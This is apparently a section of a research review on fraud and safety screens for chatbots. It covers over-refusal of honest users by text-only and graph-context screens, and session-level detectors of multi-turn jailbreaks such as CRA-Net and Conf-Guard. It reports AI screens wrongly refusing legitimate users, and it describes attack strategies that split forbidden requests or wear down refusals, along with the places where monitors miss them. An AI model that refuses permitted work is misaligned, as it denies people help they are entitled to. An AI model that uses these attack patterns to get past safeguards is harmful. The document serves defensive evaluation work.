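If errors were independent, a screen with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would wrongly refuse at least once in about 18% of honest 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^20). Jiang and colleagues measured a smaller rise than this formula predicts. The text-only screen refused 21.25% of honest sessions at the first message. Four independent decisions at that rate would refuse 61.5% of sessions, but the measured share was 36.25%. For the temporal graph, the formula predicts 95.4%, and the measured share was 83.75%. One reason is that a session ended once the screen passed it, so many honest users never faced a fourth decision. Another is that errors cluster, since a screen that doesn't flag someone's first message is less likely to flag the next.

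The screen with graph context kept refusing honest users at later messages. This temporal-graph screen eventually refused 24 of the 37 honest sessions that it hadn't refused at once, or about two thirds. The text-only screen later refused 12 of its 63, or about a fifth.

The text-only screen refused 46.25% of honest messages shown on their own, more than twice its refusal rate for the first message of a conversation. If these were the last messages of their sequences, as in the single-turn scam test, then closing messages looked much more suspicious out of context than opening ones. The screen refused 77.5% of the scams in both positions, so its d′ would have been 1.55 for opening messages and only 0.85 for closing ones. A developer who tested a screen only on opening messages would overestimate how well it distinguishes scams from honest messages later in the sequence.

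Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in chatbots over 20 turns in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. They wrote 30 scenarios, such as a German lesson or a world of magic, and 20 requests for each that were harmless in context but often alarming out of it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered an average of 70% of requests over the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which means about 51% over the last 15. Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

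However, the researchers described the scenario to the models only at the first turn. At later turns, a model received the new request and up to four of its latest answers. By turn six, it might have had no clear sign that a question about buying weapons was a translation exercise. The decline may therefore reflect lost context, and it might not occur in a screen that keeps the whole conversation.

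### A low score that did not reassure the screen

Graph context made a screen refuse many honest people even though the risk scores in the summary were good. These scores come from a neural network called a *graph encoder*. The temporal encoder gave scams an average score of 0.80 and honest messages 0.07, while the static encoder gave them 0.77 and 0.35. Even with the low scores for honest messages in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 87.5% of honest replay sessions in one selection of 160 cases and 88.75% in another.

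The encoder may have succeeded partly because the cases were easy. Jiang and colleagues trained it to predict a risk value that fixed rules compute from features of the messages, such as requests for payments or passwords. A routine status update contains few such requests, but a genuine bank alert might contain several and score much like a scam.

To test whether the language model used the score, the researchers gave each scam another scam's score and left the rest of the summary unchanged. AUSR, their measure of early refusal, changed by no more than 0.03 in either direction. This is only weak evidence that the model ignored the score, because nearly all the scams had scores between 0.68 and 0.85. Most swaps replaced one high score with another, so even a model that relied heavily on the score would probably have made similar decisions.

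The same swap is more informative for honest messages, where the researchers replaced the correct low scores with the high scores of scams. The table gives the share of honest cases refused in the two selections. The refusal rate rose between having no graph and having a graph with a false high score, and the last column shows how much of that rise had already occurred with the correct score.

| Test | No graph | Graph with correct score | Graph with a scam's score | Share of the rise already present |
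|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, static | 44.4%, 46.9% | 68.8%, 69.4% | 90.0%, 90.0% | 53%, 52% |
| One message, temporal | 44.4%, 46.9% | 72.5%, 68.8% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 85%, 78% |
| Replay, static | 34.4%, 36.9% | 97.5%, 94.4% | 98.1%, 98.8% | 99%, 93% |
| Replay, temporal | 34.4%, 36.9% | 87.5%, 88.8% | 98.1%, 97.5% | 83%, 86% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of graph fields accounts for "roughly three quarters" of the cost in each of these comparisons. The eight shares average 79% but range from 52% to 99%. The highest shares are the least informative because, with the static graph in replay, the screen already refused nearly everyone, so a false high score could add very few refusals.

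The size of the score mattered, but refusals did not rise in proportion to it. In the single-message tests, the false scores raised the static encoder's average from 0.35 to around 0.77 and added about 21 points to the refusal rate. They raised the temporal encoder's average much further, from 0.07 to around 0.80, but added only five or six points. If the model had treated the score as a degree of risk, the temporal encoder's larger increase should have added more refusals than the static encoder's.

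The researchers attribute the larger effect to the presence of the fields, but it could have other causes. Other details in the summary, such as how often the same organisation appears in other cases, might have made the model more likely to refuse. If the summary for an honest message also kept the fraud category of the scam it replaced, that would have given the model a direct reason to refuse. Sending a summary with neutral values in every field would isolate the effect of the fields' presence.

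### Two more differences in the prompt

The screen's instructions were to "prefer REJECT" when the message or the graph context indicated a scam or coordinated risk. The screen could ask a question only as a brief clarification, and the instructions included no example of a message to pass. They were the same in every condition, so they can't explain the gap on their own. But they presented graph context only as a possible reason to refuse, so a model following them might never treat a low score as a reason to pass a message.

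The graph also changed the prompt's list of allowed evidence tags, which the screen had to use to justify each decision. A program built this list from both the message and the graph. In the text-only version, an honest message with no suspicious words could have an empty list. With a graph, the list might include "organization_signal" simply because the summary named an organisation, or "sender_reuse" because the organisation or type of sender appeared more than once. A score of 0.7 or more added "risk_score_high", so the false high scores usually came with a written warning too.

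Jiang and colleagues write that the prompts differed only in the graph block, but their description of the tag list contradicts this. Keeping the tag list the same across prompts would show how much it contributed. They ran the score tests only on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and nobody has tested whether GPT-5.4-mini misreads low scores in the same way.

### One small fix and four untested ones

Telling the screen not to reject routine updates without direct evidence of fraud recovered some of the loss. Refusals of honest replay sessions fell from 85% to 70% with the temporal graph and from 80% to 60% for single messages. These results come from one selection for Qwen, apparently of 20 cases, so they amount to three and four fewer refusals. Jiang and colleagues report that the graph's advantage on scams "did not collapse" but give no figure, so it is impossible to say whether the new wording made the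 screen better at telling fraud from honest use or only less strict. The results from Gupta and Tanwisuth would suggest that it only made the screen less strict.

The researchers also propose four remedies that they have not tested:

- **Hide low scores:** include the graph summary only when the risk score exceeds a threshold.
- **Explain low scores:** tell the screen that a low score means the encoder found no sign of escalation.
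- **Leave out empty fields:** remove parts of the summary that contain no useful information.
- **Retrain the screen:** fine-tune it on honest cases with low scores and scams with high ones.

Hiding low scores has the clearest potential. If the encoder separated scams from honest messages perfectly, scams would get the temporal graph and honest messages would get the text-only prompt. At the first message, the screen would then refuse 95% of scams and 21.25% of honest sessions, the same false-alarm rate as the text-only screen. Its d′ would be about 2.4, an improvement over 1.55. This gain would depend on the encoder doing as well on genuine bank alerts as it did on generated status updates. If it did, the encoder might be able to make the decision by itself.

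### Honest messages that sound like fraud

The program that built the tag list worked partly by matching words. It tagged a message for "reward" if the message mentioned a job or salary, for "urgency" if it mentioned a deadline, and for "emotion" if it mentioned a friend, all of which honest people mention every day.

XSTest, a widely used set of 450 test prompts, is used to check whether chatbots and their filters overreact to words in this way. It includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Recent filters do well on it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one called Arbiter, which reasons through a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before deciding and wrongly flags 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Jordan gave six current models nearly 6,000 harmless prompts from public collections.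 The models' results on the older sets were close to perfect, so those sets are no longer useful for distinguishing good models from better ones.

Filters still wrongly flag some harmless prompts that resemble attacks. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a model. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite filter wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, but a filter that rarely flags anything will also rarely flag honest users. In another test, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two versions of ShieldGemma caught no more than 1% of harmful financial content.

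People make the same kind of mistake. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) asked participants to sort workplace emails into phishing and honest ones. Each additional feature typical of phishing lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 32% for honest emails, but raised them for phishing emails. Suspicious features are real evidence, so neither a person nor a model can ignore them, but it is hard to weigh them correctly when there is also a good explanation.

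One remedy is to train on pairs of harmful and harmless texts that share the same vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose training data includes about 156,000 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Each counterpart stays on the same topic and keeps the sensitive words where possible, but has a legitimate purpose, so the filter can't rely on those words alone to choose the right label. For fraud, a pair might be a fake and a genuine notice about the same late payment. This could fail when the two texts are nearly identical and only the sender differs, because training on the wording can't then teach the filter to tell them apart.

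Yuan, Nie and colleagues tried to reduce these refusals without retraining the model. They identified the word that had probably triggered a refusal and had a language model rephrase the request without it. With Llama 2 13B, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 86.8% to 97.5%, and the share of harmful requests answered rose from 28.5% to 32.0%. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. But d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.4, so the rephrasing seems to have made the model better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less strict. An operator could in principle use some of that gain to tighten the refusal threshold again.

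Some apparent false alarms are defensible. In its error analysis, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the filter wrongly flagged figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down". But a notable portion of the other prompts counted as false alarms arguably deserved a flag and were mislabeled in the test set.

### Not every screen is too suspicious

In tests on fraud itself, models differ widely in how they balance false alarms against missed scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested language models on over 175,000 real scam texts from Reddit posts, and on honest messages from a collection of casual conversations. A version of Mistral 7B that its developer had trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the honest messages. GPT-5 and two Llama models had relatively few false alarms but missed many of the scams. They most often missed "wrong number" texts, in which a stranger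 pretends to have misdialled and waits for a reply. According to the paper, operators of spam filters typically keep both error rates below 1%, and none of the models came close.

The casual conversations make the 60.2% look even worse, since a chat about films has little in common with a scam. For the same reason, the low false-alarm rates of GPT-5 and the Llama models may not hold for genuine delivery notices and bank alerts, which look more like scams.

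Models trained on fraud can also produce few false alarms. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that Gemini mislabelled 351 of 1,426 honest messages as scams, or about a quarter, while two small models trained for the task mislabelled four each. The researchers tested those two models on the kind of data they had used for training. The fraud-trained Mistral model was tested on unfamiliar messages, which a screen also receives when people start to write about something new.

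Kang and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they tested 19 filters on harmful content from eight areas, including finance, and on harmless content about the same topics. The filters generally missed harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content, but individual filters differed widely. If the finance items were split equally between harmful and harmless, as the researchers intended, their scores imply that Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught nearly as many harmful items, 83%, but wrongly flagged about 74% of the harmless ones.

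### Can an honest user recover from a refusal?

A false alarm does less harm if the person can clear it up quickly. Jiang and colleagues could not measure this, because their sessions ended at the first refusal. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured it for chatbots in *Useless but Safe?*. Their test, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. For example, a marketing student asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. In 5,970 simulated conversations, the user then explains the purpose, complains, rephrases the request or merely acknowledges the answer.

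The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many items the chatbot supplied. GPT-5.4 supplied 31.4% in its first answer. By the end of the conversation, it had supplied 65.4% if the user had explained their purpose at least once and 42.8% if not. Across the 14 models, plainly explaining the purpose raised the amount of useful information in the next answer by 16.4 points relative to a model's average. Complaining about the refusal lowered it by 7.1 points and made the answers no safer. Honest users who complain about a refusal may therefore get less help than those who explain their purpose.

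Zheng and colleagues also found that 13 of the 14 models supplied more information over a conversation with explanations than when the user stated the purpose at the start. That comparison is uneven because the conversation score combines information from several answers, while the other score covers only one. Requesting several answers in both cases would be fairer.

The explanations also made harmful answers more common. The share of conversations with at least one harmful answer rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of this increase comes from counting the worst of several answers instead of a single one. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5's smaller increase shows that a chatbot can become much more helpful to honest users while keeping most of its caution. The share of useful information it supplied rose from 20.2% to 49.9%.

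Once users had explained themselves, conversations that began with a complete refusal ended with about the same level of harm as those that began with partial help. The initial refusal therefore gave little lasting protection and mainly delayed honest users.

This problem is harder for fraud screens. In CarryOnBench, every explanation was true because the researchers had decided in advance that the user was honest, but a scammer can send a fraud screen the same words. An explanation helps the screen tell honest users from scammers only if it includes something the screen can check, such as an order number or a call back to the bank's published number.

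## Can a detector that follows the whole conversation catch more with fewer false alarms?

A detector that scores the whole conversation so far could in principle catch more fraud and refuse fewer honest people, because it has more evidence. A scam built from harmless-looking parts shows up only when the detector puts the parts together, and an explanation in the fourth message can clear an honest user only if the detector connects it with the first three. Most of the experiments concern attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots, not scams, and their results are much less encouraging than this argument.

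### The formal case

Mishra and colleagues define a failure that a session-level detector can catch and a turn-level detector cannot. In their notation, a session has turns t₁ to tₙ, g(tᵢ) is the risk score of a turn judged alone, and G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is a score that also depends on the earlier turns. The session breaks the rules, yet

max g(tᵢ) < τ and max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ,

where τ is the threshold for turns and θ the threshold for sessions.

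These conditions don't cover honest sessions. A detector that gave every conversation the maximum score would meet the second condition and flag everyone, so only experiments can show whether following the conversation makes a screen better at telling attacks from honest sessions.

### Three signals of a session going wrong

The detector built by Mishra and colleagues updates three signals after each turn. The first is *drift* from the opening topic. A small language model converts the user's initial request and a summary of the current conversation into lists of numbers, e₀ and eₜ, that represent their meaning. Drift is

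S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ).

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, about 1 when the topics are unrelated, and at most 2.

The second signal measures how much the chatbot has *disclosed* about each person or organisation:

S₂(t) = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ.

Here aₖ is the share of a fixed list of facts about person k that the chatbot has revealed, wₖ is the total sensitivity of the revealed facts, and wₖᵐᵃˣ is the total if the chatbot revealed the whole list. A public fact adds 0.05 to wₖ, an internal one 0.10, a confidential one 0.20 and a restricted one 0.35.

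Suppose the list for an employee contains a name and employer (public), a role and location (internal), and a schedule and contact details (confidential). The maximum weight is 0.70. After the chatbot reveals the name and role, S₂ is 0.15 × (2/6)² / 0.70, or about 0.02. If it then reveals the employer and schedule, S₂ rises to 0.40 × (4/6)² / 0.70, or about 0.25. Doubling the number of facts raises the score more than tenfold because a nearly complete profile is much more useful to an impostor than a few details.

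The third signal rises when the chatbot *refuses less often* than before:

S₃(t) = −(slope of the refusals over the last w turns).

A refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, and w is normally six. If a chatbot refuses three times and then answers three times, the best-fitting line through those six points falls by about 0.26 per turn, so S₃ is about 0.26.

Honest conversations can raise all three signals. People change the subject, and a new employee may need to know a colleague's role, location and schedule. The third signal is a particular problem because refusals also fall when an honest user explains a request that the chatbot had misunderstood. A detector that relies on this signal could flag people for clearing up a false alarm.

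### Nearly perfect on familiar wording

To test the signals, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 sessions with eight user turns each. In the attacks, the user splits up a forbidden request, wears down the chatbot's refusals, or collects facts about a person. They matched each kind of attack with an equal number of honest sessions on similar topics. They kept 240 sessions for the final test and set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a separate validation set.

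They first rescaled drift and refusals to run from 0 to 1, then combined the signals in a weighted sum, with default weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for disclosure and 0.20 for falling refusals. Next they trained CRA-Net, a network with about 52,000 parameters that takes the signals from each turn as input, along with features such as the length of each answer. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the sessions and repeated the training and testing. The table also includes CRA-Net DA, a version trained to ignore features specific to one kind of attack, and GPT-4o-mini as a judge of whole transcripts.

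| Detector | AUROC, original wording | False alarms, original | AUROC, reworded | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum barely beat guessing overall, but its performance varied widely by attack type. On the original wording, its AUROC was 0.985 for attacks that split up a request and 1.000 for those that wore down refusals, but only 0.159 for those that collected facts about a person. In that last group, honest users asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, so their sessions contained more names and places than the attacks, which targeted fictional people. The disclosure signal therefore gave the honest sessions higher scores.

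CRA-Net learned to detect all three kinds of attack, with one false alarm in 120 honest sessions. Much of that success came from recognising templates, since more varied wording raised its false-alarm rate to 42.5%. It also failed on some kinds of attack it had not seen in training. When the researchers left the sessions about collecting facts out of training, the network scored every such attack lower than every honest session of that type, for an AUROC of 0.000. When they left out the sessions in which refusals were worn down, it still had an AUROC of 1.000 on those attacks, probably because a decline in refusals looks much the same whatever the topic.

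The comparison also lacks an ordinary filter that scores one turn at a time. Including one would show whether each turn of these attacks looks harmless on its own, and how much the conversation history improves detection.

GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly, so the transcripts contained enough information to separate every attack from every honest session. Mishra and colleagues treat the model as an upper bound instead of a practical detector because it is slow, sends conversations to an outside company and costs money. But they put the cost at about $0.0003 per session, or $300 per million sessions, so privacy and delay would matter more to many services. Judging the conversation again after each turn would cost more.

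### Attacks from another source

Mishra and colleagues also tested the detectors on 750 attacks from a different collection and 222 honest chats, all with three user turns. CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.919 and CRA-Net DA reached 0.929. They also ran two ready-made safety filters on the full transcripts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 0.997, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 from 0.996 on the reworded synthetic sessions.

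The paper describes these attacks as written by humans, but they come from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of largely machine-written conversations. Yu, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues, and edited by hand only when GPT-4's safety rules interfered. The last turn contains the harmful question but refers back to an earlier turn for a key detail. In one example, the user mentions schizophrenia and later asks for insults aimed at "a person with this condition".

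A detector needs the history to know which condition the user means, but the request for insults is plain from the last message. These attacks therefore test whether a detector can follow a reference, which is easier than noticing a danger that builds gradually. Yu and colleagues compared the dialogues with the original prompts and found that harmful answers became more common in three of five models and less common in the other two, so the references did not reliably help the attacker. The rate rose from 14.5% to 39.4% for Llama 2 but fell from 34.9% to 11% for Llama 3.

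An AUROC of 0.919 is also a poor guide to how CRA-Net would perform with a threshold chosen in advance. At the threshold set on synthetic sessions, it caught only 20.7% of the new attacks and flagged 1.8% of the honest chats. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the attacks raised false alarms to 16.2%. An operator would need labelled examples of the new attacks to know how far to lower the threshold.

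Mishra and colleagues recommend using honest chats to set the threshold instead, so that the operator controls false alarms directly. They report that, at a threshold of 0.492 chosen this way, CRA-Net DA caught every synthetic attack and flagged at most 1% of honest chats. But they also report that the same detector caught only 90% of those attacks at a lower threshold of 0.476. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks, so the two results can't both be right for the same trained network. The method is sensible, but this result is not good evidence for it.

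### A guarantee about missed attacks

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, approach the threshold from the other direction, by guaranteeing the share of attacks that a screen stops in time. Conf-Guard can use any score that changes during a conversation. Low scores mean danger, so it ends the conversation at the first turn t where

s(z₁ … zₜ) ≤ λ.

Here zₜ is the user's message and the chatbot's answer at turn t, and λ is the threshold. Conf-Guard checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds the one that triggers a stop. Raising λ makes Conf-Guard stop conversations sooner.

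To choose λ, the operator collects n malicious conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. The operator then picks the lowest λ that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the target share. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, (n + 1)γ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the screen must stop 55 of the 60.

The requirement is 55 instead of 54 because the guarantee concerns the next attack. Each of the 60 attacks has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. Conf-Guard sorts these thresholds and uses the 55th. If the next attack comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 61 positions in the sorted list. Conf-Guard stops the attack in at least 55 of those positions, so the probability of stopping it is at least 55/61, or about 90.2%.

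This method, *conformal prediction*, makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed and does not require an accurate detector. It does require the conversations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but attackers can still adapt from one turn to the next within a conversation.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 60 attacks that an operator might have collected. If the attacks are independent, a screen calibrated on one set would usually stop between 82% and 96% of future attacks. A larger set narrows this range. With fewer than nine attacks, the screen can meet a 90% target only by stopping every conversation immediately.

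### What the guarantee leaves out

Conf-Guard's guarantee does not limit the false-alarm rate, because its calibration set contains no honest conversations. A detector that stopped everyone at the first message would satisfy the guarantee. A poor score therefore causes more false alarms, which the operator has to measure separately on honest traffic.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers unlike those in the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, and it met its target in most but not all cases. Fraudsters who discover what a screen blocks will change their methods, so a calibration set will gradually stop resembling the attacks the screen faces.

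Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on six sets of conversations. In four sets, which used either Gemini or GPT models, one language model attacked another. The other two combined attacks by Scale AI's human testers with honest conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new answers to the human attackers' messages, so these were replay attacks. Each source of attacks (Gemini, GPT and the human testers) has one set with the chatbot's normal safety behaviour and one in which the researchers told it to comply with the attacker's final request.

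The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when each detector screened the chatbot's answers and stopped 5% of honest conversations. The 5% is a share of whole conversations, so it already includes false alarms that build up over several turns. For each set, the researchers used a validation set to choose which version of Conf-Guard to test.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3, latest turn | Llama Guard 3, with history | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | Conf-Guard |
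|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 22.1% | 42.8% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT, told to comply | 28.4% | 59.1% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 35.1% | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini, told to comply | 47.6% | 73.1% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Human attacks | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 34.9% | 19.8% |
| Human attacks, told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 47.2% |

Conf-Guard let through 3.8% of the synthetic GPT attacks. Attacks written by people succeeded 19.8% of the time when the chatbot behaved normally and 47.2% of the time when it had to comply. Much of that gap comes from the chatbot, since without a screen about 51% of the human attacks would have succeeded against its normal behaviour and all of them when it had to comply. Conf-Guard therefore prevented about 61% of the otherwise successful human attacks under normal behaviour and 53% under forced compliance.

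These results also show that a strong guarantee can require many false alarms. At 5% false alarms, the guaranteed detection rate was 95% for the synthetic GPT attacks but only 44.5% for the human attacks on the compliant chatbot. The chosen version still missed 19.1% of those human attacks while stopping 15% of honest conversations. Catching 90% of them would have required stopping even more honest conversations.

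A fraud screen often has less evidence than Conf-Guard had here, because it has a stranger's message but no chatbot answer that might reveal the danger. A second experiment is a closer comparison, because Conf-Guard had to act on the user's messages before the chatbot replied. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it failed to stop 1.9% of synthetic GPT conversations by the first malicious message, compared with about 60% of conversations with human attackers.

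### More history can make detection worse

Giving Llama Guard 3 the conversation history made it worse on all four synthetic sets. On the Gemini set, the share of successful attacks rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. The history barely changed the results on the two sets of human attacks, with one more success on one and three fewer on the other. The false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, so the losses on the synthetic sets came from the filter getting worse at telling attacks from honest conversations, not from a change of threshold.

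Conf-Guard monitors the whole session, but it gained little from reading history, and its best scores came from judging each turn separately. On all six sets, the researchers selected a version that used WildGuard or another filter that judged one turn at a time. Most versions also measured how unusual the latest answer was, based on its distance from the five most similar answers in a collection of honest conversations.

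In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a very different detector. Based on an earlier method called GradSafe, it calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model answer a prompt with "Sure". Harmful prompts tend to require changes in a similar direction, so the detector compares the change each new prompt requires with that direction. The researchers applied it to windows of one or more user messages and scored each conversation by its most suspicious window.

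On 537 of the human attacks from Scale AI, the detector's accuracy fell as its window grew beyond one message, probably because harmless messages diluted the harmful ones. If one message in five is harmful, the other four pull the combined score towards normal. A session-level detector needs a way to keep track of the important details without averaging them away.

Their results also depended heavily on which honest conversations they used. With a three-message window, the AUROC was 0.98 when the honest conversations were short, polished chats written by Gemini, but 0.76 when they came from WildChat. A threshold set on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged over 90% of the real ones. Some of this difference may come from length, since most synthetic chats had only two turns.

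Judging messages separately can also fail when an attack builds up gradually from innocent requests. Sheta and colleagues tested 149 successful automated attacks of this kind, and the one-message detector had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Longer windows did worse and scored the attacks below ordinary conversations, even though the formal case for following the whole conversation is strongest for this type of attack. On another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the full history worked better than short windows, but accuracy was close to chance at every window length.

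### Two very different results for Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard did much better in one study than in the other, and the use of different measures can't explain the gap. Its AUROC of 0.997 in the first study means it could catch at least about 94% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the Conf-Guard tests, it let through 31.4% and 56.2% of the human attacks when it screened answers, and about 85% when it screened only the user's messages.

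Mishra and colleagues gave whole transcripts to a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues gave one turn at a time to a version with 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues also counted a detection as a failure if it came after the first harmful answer or malicious message, whereas scoring a finished transcript doesn't penalise late detection. Seeing earlier turns may have helped Qwen3Guard even though it hurt Llama Guard 3.

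The conversations also differed, which probably explains much of the gap. CoSafe attacks end with an openly harmful question, and Mishra and colleagues had removed honest chats that contained unsafe keywords. The human attackers disguised their requests, and the honest conversations in WildChat include more material that looks suspicious. Even within the Conf-Guard study, where the filter and method stayed the same, Qwen3Guard missed 28.8% of synthetic GPT attacks and about 85% of human ones when it saw only the user's messages.

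Mishra and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of honest chats at the threshold that caught 90% of attacks. But with an AUROC of 0.997, the false-alarm rate at that threshold could be no higher than about 6%, even if many conversations had identical scores. Either at least one of the two numbers is wrong, or the false-alarm rate comes from a different threshold. To settle the wider disagreement, researchers could run both sizes of Qwen3Guard on the same conversations, with and without history.

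### A low detection rate can come from a high threshold

Filters that are equally good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones can also differ in how many harmful ones they catch and how often their flags are correct. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 652 conversations, half of them labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 50% of the harmful conversations, and 98% of its flags were correct. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, using GPT-4o-mini in this test, caught 93%, and 82% of its flags were correct.

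Half the conversations were harmless, so these figures work out to false-alarm rates of about 1% for Llama Guard and 20% for NeMo. Both filters had a d′ of about 2.3, meaning they separated harmful from harmless conversations about equally well but used very different thresholds. The researchers' own system, Lattice, had a false-alarm rate of about 10% and a d′ of 2.7. It uses a language model to write rules from 100 labelled conversations, then revises them based on its mistakes. Those conversations came from the same collection as the test, which gave Lattice an advantage over filters built for other definitions of harm.

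Filters in production need much lower false-alarm rates than most of these experiments allow. Anthropic's current filter for Claude wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, so it would refuse something in at most about 1% of honest conversations with 20 queries. The earlier version wrongly refused about 0.38% of harmless queries, which would affect up to nearly 8% of such conversations.

With false alarms limited to at most 1% of conversations, the version of Conf-Guard chosen for the human attacks on the compliant chatbot let through 75.3% of those attacks. This result is only roughly comparable with that of Anthropic's filter, which covers a much narrower range of subjects. The test also had only 89 honest conversations, so the 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

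### Responses milder than refusal

An uncertain screen has options between refusing and doing nothing. Mishra and colleagues propose a series of steps for when a session crosses the threshold. The system would first warn the user and ask what they intend, then require extra confirmation or a new login. If the risk remained, it would hand the conversation to a more cautious model, and end the session only as a last step. The researchers did not measure how many attacks each step would stop or how much it would burden honest users.

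Suppose that a missed fraud does 1,000 units of harm, a wrongful refusal does 20 and an unnecessary warning does 1. If the screen can only refuse or let the session continue, refusing does less harm once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2%. If it can also show a warning that stops half of all frauds, the warning does the least harm when the chance of fraud is between about 0.2% and 3.7%, and refusing does the least harm above that.

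The warning would protect some people whom the screen would otherwise ignore and spare some honest users a refusal. But the benefit depends on people heeding it. If it stopped only one fraud in ten, it would be the best choice only between about 1% and 2.1%. A scammer can also tell the target to expect a warning and explain it away, and frequent false warnings may make people ignore the real ones.

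These decisions need a score that works as a probability. Even if a detector ranks conversations well, a score of 0.6 could mean a 1% or a 20% chance of fraud. CRA-Net's poor results with a threshold from synthetic sessions suggest that operators would have to check what the scores mean on their own traffic, and check again whenever the attacks changed.

Asking the user a question helps only if the screen can check the answer, and it can leave honest users waiting. The text-only screen that Jiang and colleagues tested was still questioning more than a quarter of honest users when their messages ran out.

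A delay works against scams that depend on urgency because it gives the target time to call the bank or talk to a relative. It does little harm for a routine purchase, but it could do serious harm if the money is for rent due that day. So a delay can be reasonable for a first payment to a stranger but excessive for a regular payment to a landlord.

A second check by a stronger model can remove many false alarms before users notice them. Suppose the first detector flags 5% of honest sessions and the second clears nine tenths of these, so 0.5% end in a refusal. If each detector catches 95% of the frauds it sees, the pair catches about 90%, roughly five percentage points less than the first detector alone. The operator pays for the stronger model only on the small share of sessions that the first detector flags.

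*Human review* can take account of facts that a model can't check, but reviewers are slow and sometimes disagree. A service with 100,000 honest sessions a day and a 5% false-alarm rate would send them 5,000 honest sessions daily. At two minutes each, reviewing these false alarms alone would take about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, one person could review them in less than two hours.

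## What must a test contain for its result to be trusted?

The number of reviewers a bank needs depends on its screen's false-alarm rate, and an estimate of that rate is only as reliable as the test that produced it. A tester has to choose honest conversations, a way of grading, an attacker and a number of cases, roughly in that order. Researchers have made mistakes at each step, and one mistake made a nearly useless detector look almost perfect.

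### Honest conversations that match the harmful ones

Mishra and colleagues found that mistake in a public collection of 1,800 conversations built from CoSafe. In 750 of them, the user works towards a harmful request over three turns. The other 1,050, the comparison group, have one user turn each, so a program that only counted turns would get an AUROC of 1.0. The researchers' weighted sum of signals scored 0.9999, largely for the same reason, since a conversation with one turn cannot drift from its opening topic.

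The comparison group was not made up of honest users either, since many of its conversations were direct requests for something harmful. GPT-4o-mini read the full transcripts but got an AUROC of only 0.659, much worse than a program that counted to three. This is probably because the model detected harm in both groups.

The researchers then replaced the comparison group with 132 honest chats of three turns each, and the weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083. The weighted sum rated most honest chats as riskier than the attacks because ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do. In a separate check, a threshold set on the original collection flagged all 120 honest chats.

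Mishra and colleagues avoided this flaw in their own test set by matching the attacks with *harmless twins*, honest sessions of the same length on similar topics. With good twins, the two groups differ only in what the screen should detect.

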